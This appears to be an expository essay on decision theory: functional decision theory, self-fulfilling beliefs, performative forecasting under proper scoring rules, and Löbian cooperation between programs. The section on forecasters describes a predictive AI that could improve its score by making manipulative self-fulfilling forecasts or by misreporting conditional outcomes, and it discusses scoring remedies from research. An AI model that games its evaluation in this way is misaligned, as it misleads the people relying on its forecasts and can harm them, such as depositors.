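FDT's name occurs on both sides of its own definition, but this circularity is harmless. On the left, the name stands for the act the agent will work out. On the right, it appears in quotation marks (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining) and names a variable in the agent's model of the world. The agent can name this variable without knowing its value, just as we can write "let y be the answer" before solving an equation. It tries each possible value in turn and never has to run FDT again inside the calculation. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a finite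 program can contain such a description of itself.

Even if an FDT agent is almost certain that it will one-box, and so that the box is full, it won't switch to taking both boxes at the last moment. To evaluate two-boxing, it imagines that its decision function outputs "two-box", in which case the Predictor would probably have left the box empty. The agent's forecast of its own choice doesn't affect the comparison.

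FDT doesn't recommend acting on every correlation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking case, a lesion replaces the gene, and FDT permits smoking because the lesion doesn't evaluate the agent's decision function. They argue that this case differs from Newcomb's problem even by CDT's standards. If a follower of CDT could bind herself to one-box before the Predictor makes its forecast, she would do so, because this would cause the Predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this wouldn't affect the lesion.

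FDT also has Mary cooperate with Peter, and this doesn't require him to be a perfect predictor. Suppose that Peter continues only if he expects Mary to cooperate, and that he is right with probability r whether she would cooperate or betray him. If Mary's decision function leads her to cooperate, she gets 1 with probability r. If it leads her to betray him, she gets 2 with probability 1 − r. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if r is above 2/3.

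Yudkowsky and Soares take a case with the same structure from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will help only if this person will pay $1,000 after reaching the city. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who wouldn't lose $990,000. Yet once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see no reason to pay.

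### What would follow from a different output?

A follower of CDT can object that this begs the question. One-boxing obviously wins if we assume that the box would have been empty had the agent two-boxed, but two-boxers deny that assumption. Fourny largely concedes the point, saying that Newcomb's story doesn't specify what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In his view, one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make different assumptions.

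The answer may depend on *how* the choice would have been different. Suppose the agent is a computer program that one-boxes, and the Predictor has run a copy of it. If a stray particle had struck the computer after the prediction and changed its output, the agent would have taken both boxes and found the million. If the program's reasoning had led to two-boxing, the copy's would have too, and the opaque box would have been empty. Both counterfactuals are true, but an agent that decides by reasoning seems closer to the second case, which favours FDT. A two-boxer can still reply that the agent is choosing what to do now, with the contents of the boxes already fixed, and not what the copy did earlier.

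The dispute is sharpest when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. FDT recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT and EDT would themselves commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 behind. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box. If the Predictor is 99% accurate and knows about the blindfold, she can expect $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so it is worth up to $979,000 to her.

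This is a good argument for wanting to be an FDT agent before the forecast. It is also an argument for leaving the $1,000 behind after seeing the million only if belonging to the best policy makes an act rational. Schwarz already grants in describing the case that irrational people do better, so their greater wealth won't persuade him.

Another objection concerns the phrase "if the function had a different output". If a function returns "one-box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so it can't return "two-box" for that input in any possible world. On Lewis's account, any counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is automatically true. "If the function had returned 'two-box', the box would have been empty" is therefore true, but so is "if the function had returned 'two-box', the box would have been full", which means an agent can't use such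 claims to compare its options.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. This shows that people can reason usefully about impossibilities they haven't yet recognised. It helps less once an agent has proved which act it will choose, because anything at all follows from the assumption that it chooses the other one. (Agents that choose by searching for proofs have to avoid this trap.)

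It doesn't help either to ask what would happen if the agent used a *different* decision function, because the Predictor modelled the one the agent actually has. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent would have to imagine the Predictor forecasting as if the actual function behaved like the different one, which brings back the original problem.

It can also be unclear whether two systems compute the same function. William MacAskill has objected that this depends on how we interpret their symbols. If one of two calculators displays every result with a minus sign, it may be computing a different function, or the same one in a notation where the sign means nothing. A Predictor that only reads the agent's essays and correctly guesses that she will one-box is even harder to classify. It may be roughly evaluating her decision function, or just using a correlation, as with smoking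 and the lesion. FDT gives different advice in the two cases.

FDT uses the graph G to determine whether the prediction would have matched a different choice. An arrow from the decision function to the prediction means that the prediction would have been different if the function's output had been. The agent uses this arrow to work out what the prediction would have been, so whoever drew the graph has already assumed the counterfactual that the agent derives. CDT also relies on a graph, but we can test causal arrows by experiment, for instance by having people press a switch at random times and seeing whether the light comes on. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has yet shown how to discover non-causal dependence from observation and experiment, and that this may be FDT's largest open problem.

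In a debate on the discussion site LessWrong, Chris Leong raised the same worry about counterfactuals in general, arguing that we can understand them only from a point of view that already uses them. For example, if we define a counterfactual as what a model of the world predicts when we change one of its inputs, we still have to explain what it is to change one input while leaving the others alone, and that requires saying what would have stayed the same. This circularity needn't make counterfactuals meaningless, since we may have no simpler concepts with which to define our most basic ones. But it means that a definition of "would have" is unlikely to settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

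The user tailcalled replied in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022) that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution comes close to testing true counterfactuals, because it produces many organisms with slightly different DNA and the world determines how each fares. If evolution selects agents for achieving certain results, the best of them will reason causally. On this view, we can explain why agents use counterfactuals without first defining what a counterfactual is.

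This explains why such reasoning is useful, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. In a population that often faces a Predictor who reads DNA, a gene for one-boxing affects both the prediction and the act, so its carriers usually get the million and the gene spreads. But suppose an experimenter waits until the Predictor has filled the boxes, then randomly assigns people to take one box or both. Those assigned both get $1,000 more on average. The population case compares people with different genes, while the experiment varies only the act. We already need a view about counterfactuals to decide which comparison shows what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

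## May an agent choose a belief that makes itself true?

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the boxes would have contained if the agent had chosen differently. One can also approach the problem through the agent's beliefs about itself, because some of these beliefs help make themselves true.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a pure case in 2013, called Leap. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, summoning the courage to jump. Confidence helps him, and his chance of getting across equals his degree of belief that he will. If he is 90% confident, for example, his chance is 90%. Whatever his confidence, it matches his chance, so every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

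Bob can't work out from evidence how confident to be, because his chance of getting across depends on how confident he becomes. Aiming for accuracy doesn't help much either. A common measure of inaccuracy is the quadratic penalty, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Bob's confidence is x, his chance is also x, and his expected penalty is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at x = 0.5, 0.09 at x = 0.9, and zero at x = 1 and x = 0. By this measure, being certain of falling is just as good as being certain of getting across, so Bob's strong reason to prefer the second has nothing to do with accuracy.

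In another of Greaves's cases, Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while ten more children are indoors and can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her exists, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that the child doesn't exist, all ten will come out. Believing her eyes gives her an expected penalty of 0.25 for each of the ten, or 2.5 in total. If she denies what she sees, her penalty is 1 for the visible child and none for the others, so her beliefs are more accurate overall.

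Konek and Levinstein discuss this in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* as a challenge to the view that accuracy is the fundamental good of belief. They call the offer a bribe and say that our ordinary idea of rational belief doesn't allow Emily to take it. But Bob can be confident without believing anything false, whereas Emily's denial is false when she makes it. So a theory could allow Bob to choose his confidence and still forbid Emily to take the bribe.

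### Being right whatever you predict

The philosopher David Velleman thinks that ordinary decisions resemble Leap. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a belief that you will do something because you hold that very belief. At an ice-cream counter you may expect to say "chocolate", and so you say it. If you had expected to say "raspberry", you would have said that. You will be right whichever prediction you affirm, though you can't correctly affirm both. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom and uses it to explain why we seem free when we decide.

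You keep this freedom even if a Predictor knows which flavour you will choose, because your own prediction would still bring about the act. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* compares Velleman's account with several others and doesn't assume that the freedom we seem to have is real. It notes that Joyce and Levi use epistemic freedom mainly to explain which options are rationally available to an agent.

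An agent can choose only among beliefs that would come true if the agent held them. Suppose you are 90% sure that you will get up at six tomorrow, but people in your state of mind get up only 30% of the time. Your belief is then not a fixed point. *On decision-prediction fixed points* claims that weakness of will is just a failure to predict yourself, and recommends choosing the most productive of the beliefs that would come true. A commenter objects that the part of a person that makes plans may not control the part that stays in bed. That seems right, so you need to know how your actions respond to your beliefs before you can choose which belief to hold.

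### Fixed-point decision theory

Abram Demski's fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, starts from this response. Demski credits the name to Scott Garrabrant. An agent usually begins with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each way things might be. In FixDT, it begins with a map b from distributions to distributions. For any distribution p the agent might adopt, b(p) gives the probabilities that would hold if it adopted p. If the agent thinks its beliefs make no difference to the world, b(p) is the same for every p.

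The agent chooses its probabilities in two steps:

1. It keeps only the distributions for which b(p) = p, so that adopting p doesn't make p wrong.
2. Among these, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities in p.

In Leap, b(x) = x, so every degree of confidence passes the first step, and Bob, who wants to live, becomes certain that he will succeed. The theory doesn't let Emily trade one accurate belief for ten others, or for money, because the visible child is there whatever she believes. Her only fixed point gives that child a probability of 1 and each of the other ten 1/2.

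FixDT doesn't need a separate list of acts. Suppose a robot's motor switches on when the robot is sure that it will, and stays off when the robot is sure that it won't. The robot then chooses what the motor does by choosing a belief about it, and b has a fixed point for each act, as it does for Velleman's ice-cream buyer.

The first step could leave the agent with no probabilities to choose from. One example is the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below one half." If the agent's probability is below one half, the sentence is true and b returns 1. If it is one half or more, the sentence is false and b returns 0. No probability matches what b returns, just as no forecast came true for the contrary agent.

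Demski avoids this by requiring b to be continuous, so it can't jump. For instance, b could fall in a straight line from 1 at 49% to 0 at 51%, which maps 50% to itself and so gives a fixed point. For any continuous b, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, as it does with published forecasts, provided that the set of distributions is suitably closed and bounded. Demski defends the requirement as a limit on self-knowledge, since an agent that can't distinguish 49.9% from 50.1% in itself can't say exactly where the jump comes. The drawback is that an onlooker who knows the agent's probability is exactly 50% can see that the sentence is false, while the agent gives it a 50% chance of being true.

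### Three ways to believe in Newcomb's problem

Let x be the agent's probability that it will one-box, and suppose that the agent tends to do what it expects to do, with a slight leaning turning into a stronger one:

b(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

This formula squares the odds, so an agent that gives odds of 3 to 2 on one-boxing will in fact one-box with odds of 9 to 4. Suppose also that the prediction always matches the act, even when the agent's choice is partly random.

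Apart from x = 0, a fixed point must satisfy x = x² + (1 − x)², or 2x² − 3x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 1/2 and x = 1. Aaronson's formula for an agent that randomises, 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x), gives the value of each fixed point. Being sure of two-boxing (x = 0) is worth $1,000, an even chance (x = 1/2) is worth $500,500, and being sure of one-boxing (x = 1) is worth $1,000,000. Under FixDT, the agent should be sure that it will one-box.

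An agent could also look for a fixed point by repeatedly replacing its belief with what b returns.

| Starting belief | After one step | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 49% | 48% | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% | 65% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |

The fixed point at 1/2 is *repelling* because the slope of b there is 2, so each step roughly doubles a small deviation from it. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are *attracting* because the slope at both is zero, so small deviations shrink very quickly. With this method, an agent that starts at 49% ends up with $1,000, just as an agent in Skyrms's model of deliberation can end up in the worse of two equilibria. A FixDT agent compares all the fixed points first, so its starting belief doesn't matter.

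Followers of CDT will object to how FixDT compares these beliefs. FixDT values x = 1 as if the box were certainly full and x = 0 as if it were certainly empty. If the agent's belief makes no difference to the contents, x = 0 is worth $1,000 more than x = 1. Choosing between beliefs therefore raises the same dispute as choosing between acts. FixDT also can't help an agent that will take both boxes whatever it expects of itself. For that agent, b(x) = 0 for every x, so the only belief that comes true is x = 0, which is worth $1,000.

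### Is the money a reason to believe?

Even a one-boxer may object that the agent has adopted a belief because holding it leads to a better outcome, without evidence that favours it over the alternatives. Gaifman's ban on treating one's own choice as a reason for that choice also seems to apply.

The beliefs x = 0 and x = 1 are both accurate if adopted, and the agent decides between them by comparing $1,000 with $1,000,000. Its likelihood of one-boxing results from that comparison, so the agent isn't using it as a premise. Joyce rejects as absurd the argument that an agent should one-box because it probably will, in a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), but the agent here doesn't argue that way.

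The demand for prior evidence is also hard to meet in these cases. Before Bob settles on a degree of confidence, he has no evidence that favours 100%, 0% or 50% over the others. If he may adopt only a belief that his evidence already favours, all of these are ruled out. He can let his interests decide between equally accurate beliefs without ignoring anything he knows. He still needs ordinary evidence about b, because certainty won't get him across the chasm if he is wrong to think it will.

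*Prediction and Decision* also questions the idea, which it traces to Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to different standpoints, so that combining them is illicit or a sign of bad faith. It starts with the "happy cases", in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. A convinced one-boxer who expects to one-box is an example. The reason for one-boxing must still come from something other than the prediction, and in FixDT it comes from the payoffs.

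### Beliefs an agent can't find

So far we have assumed that the agent knows b. Demski thinks an agent may have trouble if it has to learn b from experience, because it observes only outcomes, not probabilities. He imagines an agent with many hypotheses about b, each of which pushes the agent's beliefs in some direction. A hypothesis gains influence when the outcome it pushes toward happens.

In the example above, an agent that is 51% sure it will one-box does so 52% of the time. Over many rounds, hypotheses that push its belief upward will gain influence, and those that pull it back to 50% will lose influence, even though 50% is a fixed point. An agent of this kind can find the attracting fixed points but has no reliable way to find the repelling one at 50%.

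This does no harm as long as the repelling fixed point is one the agent doesn't want. But suppose its actions respond differently, so that b takes the square root of the odds. The fixed points and their payoffs are the same, but now 50% attracts and the other two repel. An agent that is 99% sure of one-boxing one-boxes only 91% of the time. If it lowers its belief to 91%, it one-boxes only 76% of the time. Complete certainty of one-boxing is still accurate and still worth $1,000,000, but an agent that starts even slightly less certain will move toward 50% as it keeps correcting its belief.

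One reply is that the agent can look for a fixed point by reversing its usual steps, since there must be one inside any region where experience pushes its beliefs outward from every side. Demski doubts that this helps a learner of the kind he describes, because a hypothesis that identifies the exact point isn't reliably rewarded for doing so and will eventually lose its influence. He presents this as a reason for pessimism, not as a proof that learning is impossible.

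An agent can also easily find a bad fixed point and stay there. Let x be the agent's probability that it will one-box, and suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about how x maps to the actual probability. The true map squares the odds, and the false map halves x. If the agent considers being certain to one-box, the true map returns 100% and the false one 50%. Their average is 75%, so certainty is not a fixed point of the average. The only fixed point is x = 0. The agent therefore expects to two-box, does so, and gets $1,000. Both hypotheses predicted this outcome, so the false one keeps its weight however often the agent plays.

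Every learner leaves some options untried, and we don't usually blame a theory of rationality for that. Demski grants this but sees an extra difficulty for FixDT. An ordinary learner can experiment with an unpromising act, as the programs in Bell and colleagues' study did. A FixDT agent can test the belief that it will one-box only by adopting it, and its first rule forbids adopting a belief that it expects to turn out wrong.

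Tilting beliefs toward success might help. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week. The actual number is always about 5% higher than the forecast, so a forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs, an honest correction to 105 leads to about 110, and the numbers keep rising. If the network instead publishes 10% less than the honest figure, the next forecast is 94.5, which leads to about 99 runs, and the numbers fall. But the published figures are then no longer honest probabilities, and once viewers notice the discount, they can adjust the forecasts back up, which increases the runs again.

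### Forecasters with a stake in being right

The network's goal was to prevent bank runs, but a forecaster whose only goal is a good score may prefer to cause one. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a machine built to make accurate predictions and raises the worry that it might do so by making predictions that bring themselves about.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this possibility mathematically. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability becomes

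f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true. Simon studied whether any such published forecast exists, but this newspaper has three. The quadratic penalty ranks these three and two that don't come true as follows.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
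| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run get the same penalty, although the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. A forecaster gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly dishonest, since the real probability after that announcement is 94.6%, and it makes the bank likely to fail.

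King and Mertens argue that a self-fulfilling prediction isn't faultless just because it is true. In the newspaper example, a forecast of 90% would be accurate, and a long record of such forecasts would look like skill, but a forecast of 10% would be just as accurate and would spare most of the depositors.

The quadratic penalty is an example of a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that experts who can't influence the outcome get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. We can see what goes wrong by splitting the expected penalty into two parts:

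(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part measures the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. The second measures how hard the outcome is to predict, and is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. If the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, the second part is constant and the expert can reduce only the first. If it does, the expert can accept a small gap to make the outcome more predictable.

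This can happen even if only one forecast would be accurate. Suppose that forecast is 60%, and each additional percentage point in the published forecast raises the actual probability by a fixed fraction of a point.

| Change in actual probability per point | Forecast with the lowest penalty | Actual probability after it | Its penalty | Penalty for the honest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
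| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.240 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic penalty. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which that probability is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. They also show that if the way the world responds to forecasts varies smoothly and randomly, then under mild assumptions a forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

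Their bounds limit how dishonest the best forecast can be. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the gap is at most half of the figure in the table's first column, so an influence of 0.2 can't produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points. In simulations, the worst cases reached this limit for influences up to 0.5. However, a nearly honest forecast can still be far from the fixed point. In a case adapted from a proof by Oesterheld and colleagues, the only honest forecast is 80%, but a forecast of 0% lowers the actual probability to 2.4%. The 0% forecast gets a penalty of 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest one.

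Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there are only two outcomes and we know a limit on the forecaster's influence, a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close as we like to the actual probability. Such a rule still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point. It is also impractical, because the stakes have to vary exponentially from one probability to another. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best forecast and the actual probability arbitrarily small in every case.

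### Separating honesty from influence

Forecasters can reach a fixed point without trying to influence anything. If we judge each new forecast against what the previous one brought about, the best forecast after p is f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues show that training methods based on this idea lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, because the forecaster treats the actual probability as fixed while improving its forecast. Ratifiability treats acts in the same way. In the newspaper's case, a first forecast below 60% leads toward 10% and one above 60% leads toward 90%. The final forecast is honest either way, but whether the bank survives depends on luck in where the first forecast falls.

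*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a 2019 follow-up to Demski's parable, points out that the people using a machine can cause self-fulfilling prophecies by accident. They ask a question, react to the answer, and ask again with their reaction included in the question, until the answer stops changing. The machine doesn't need to know anything about itself. It may also reach a fixed point in a single forecast if it believes that some predictor is always right. It then revises its predicted future until that predictor's forecast agrees with the rest.

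The post suggests asking what will happen if everyone ignores the prediction, and then what will happen if people take a particular action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain when such conditional forecasts work. In their example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing prevents the cases, so no single probability is correct. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. If we know only which things influence which, we can guarantee a correct forecast only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, which here is the officials' decision.

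The conditional claims that EDT relies on in Newcomb's problem also have this form, so an agent that follows EDT doesn't need to search for a fixed point.

A forecaster may still lie about the conditions, because we only ever observe one of them. Suppose an investor will fund whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 10%. Honest forecasts lead the investor to fund A, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A has no chance, the investor funds B and the penalty is 0.09. Nobody ever finds out about the lie, because A never starts. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for classical proper scoring rules in such settings. (Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a simpler model and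 constructed a class of rules that does deter it.)

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is for cases where someone acts on the forecast. It pays the forecaster partly according to the outcome and partly by a suitably scaled proper score. If the forecaster earns $1 when the funded project succeeds, minus a tenth of the quadratic penalty, an honest forecast is worth about 48 cents and the lie about 9 cents.

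The second remedy is to penalise only the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. We can't observe that gap directly, but we can estimate its square without bias if we see two independent outcomes of the same forecast, y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 or 0. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − f(p))², the first part of the quadratic penalty without the second. A single bank can't provide two independent outcomes, though a group of similar banks might. The newspaper's forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an average penalty of zero, so it could publish the 10% forecast for the depositors' sake without losing accuracy.

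## When does circular reasoning between two programs succeed?

When two programs try to predict each other, each prediction depends on the other, whereas a newspaper can forecast a bank run without the bank forecasting anything in return. Suppose two programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the twins' payoffs: 10 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 11 for a lone defector and 0 for its opponent. Each program can read the other's code before it acts.

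*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) treats this as a game between the two programmers. It relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If both programmers submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 10. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

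Tennenholtz also proves that mutual cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria for programs of this kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can reach any pair of average payoffs that they could get by choosing or randomising independently, as long as each gets at least 1. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other defects half the time, which gives them average payoffs of 5 and 10.5 respectively. Each program would defect if the other's text changed, so neither programmer would gain by changing their own program.

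Comparing the two programs' texts avoids the circularity because it doesn't require predicting anything. But the method is fragile, since two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other even if they would otherwise behave identically.

### Waiting for each other

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result:

```
COPY(opponent):
    return opponent(COPY)
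```

COPY, which runs its opponent and makes the same move, works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But two copies of COPY run each other forever, like an agent and a Predictor that each simulate the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent, just as the truth-teller sentence can consistently be true or false, but the computation never reaches either outcome.

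Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this by replacing the simulation with a search for a proof:

```
FAIRBOT(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FAIRBOT) = "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return "defect"
```

The proofs use the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), which can describe programs by coding them as numbers. If PA proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so each proof seems to require the other first.

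### Löb's theorem

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "PA proves φ" and ⊢ φ for the fact that PA does prove it. Löb's theorem states:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

If PA can prove □φ → φ, which says that φ is true if PA can prove it, then PA can prove φ. PA can therefore prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ only claims that PA's proofs of φ are reliable.

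This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system can prove that PA doesn't prove φ. If PA doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to PA causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to PA causes a contradiction, PA proves φ.

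Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues credit the proof that both are true to Vladimir Slepnev:

1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A. PA can check from the code that each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of step 1.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
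4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. They don't need the same source code or even the same programming language. Neither relies on the twins' argument that Gaifman rejected, because FairBot searches only for a proof about its opponent.

The same argument doesn't prove mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. Getting from "PA proves that both defect" to "both defect" within PA would require ruling out that PA also proves cooperation, and so assuming that PA is consistent. According to Barasz and colleagues, the rule for acting breaks the symmetry between two outcomes that both look consistent.

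### Searches that must end

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, so no real computer could run it. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His FairBot looks only at proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them works. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough, because the Löbian proof has a fixed pattern. It doesn't go one by one through the levels of what each program proves about the other's proofs, which would soon take more than k symbols.

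An explicit threshold for how large k has to be is still an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). The theorem therefore guarantees cooperation for some finite search, but it doesn't show that any existing computer could complete that search.

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that it cooperates if it provably does. The lemma then covers groups that cooperate whenever they can verify that they are trustworthy:

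1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because anything implies a true sentence.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), since PA can apply step 1 inside a proof.
3. ⊢ □x → x, from step 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(□x → x), because step 3 is itself a proof.
5. ⊢ x, from step 4 and the assumption.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this makes the proofs about three times more efficient.

### The same circle with a bad ending

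Löb's theorem doesn't favour good outcomes. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. PA proves that each defects if there is a proof that the other does, so the five steps above also work with "defects" in place of "cooperates". *Comparing Payor & Löb* warns more generally that people who bring about something terrible because they think it probable are going along with a self-fulfilling doom.

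*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, for a particular proof system. In that system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns the bounded FairBot into CupodBot and vice versa. If both cooperated, the swap would show that both defect, and if both defected, it would show that both cooperate. So exactly one of them cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so CupodBot must be the one that cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with the proof assistant Lean.

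FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 10 when it could safely have got 11 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
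|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot gets** | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot gets** | 11 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

For the second condition, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

### Ending the chain by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to simulation and uses randomness to make it stop. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

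```
GROUNDED(opponent):
    with probability ε: return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return opponent(GROUNDED)
```

When two of these programs play each other, each call either ends the chain or starts another call. With ε = 0.1, the chain has 1/0.1 = 10 calls on average, including the first, and exceeds 50 calls in about one game in 200. The chain ends with probability 1, and its last call always returns cooperation. Every earlier call copies that answer, so both players cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

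Unlike FairBot, GROUNDED is slightly exploitable. An unconditional defector gets 11 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2, but it would have got 10 by cooperating. No program can do better than that 10. Let q be the probability that a program defects against GROUNDED. With these payoffs, defecting always brings a program 1 more, and its opponent's cooperation is always worth 10. GROUNDED cooperates with probability 1 − 0.9q, so the other program gets 10(1 − 0.9q) + q = 10 − 8q, which is highest when q is zero. The same q applies in the simulation and the real game because the program receives the same input in both, so it can't cooperate only when it is being simulated.

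*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two methods are also compatible, since FairBot and GROUNDED form a cooperative equilibrium. Simulation has the practical advantage of working on programs nobody can prove much about, such as large neural networks. But it can be slow, and GROUNDED also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, a problem Oesterheld discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026).

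With three players, the calls can multiply. If each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others, each call leads to 1.8 new calls on average. Let h be the probability that a call finishes. It finishes if it makes no further calls or if both of its new calls finish, so h = 0.1 + 0.9h². The solutions are 1 and 1/9, and the actual probability is the smaller one. A call therefore fails to finish about 89% of the time.

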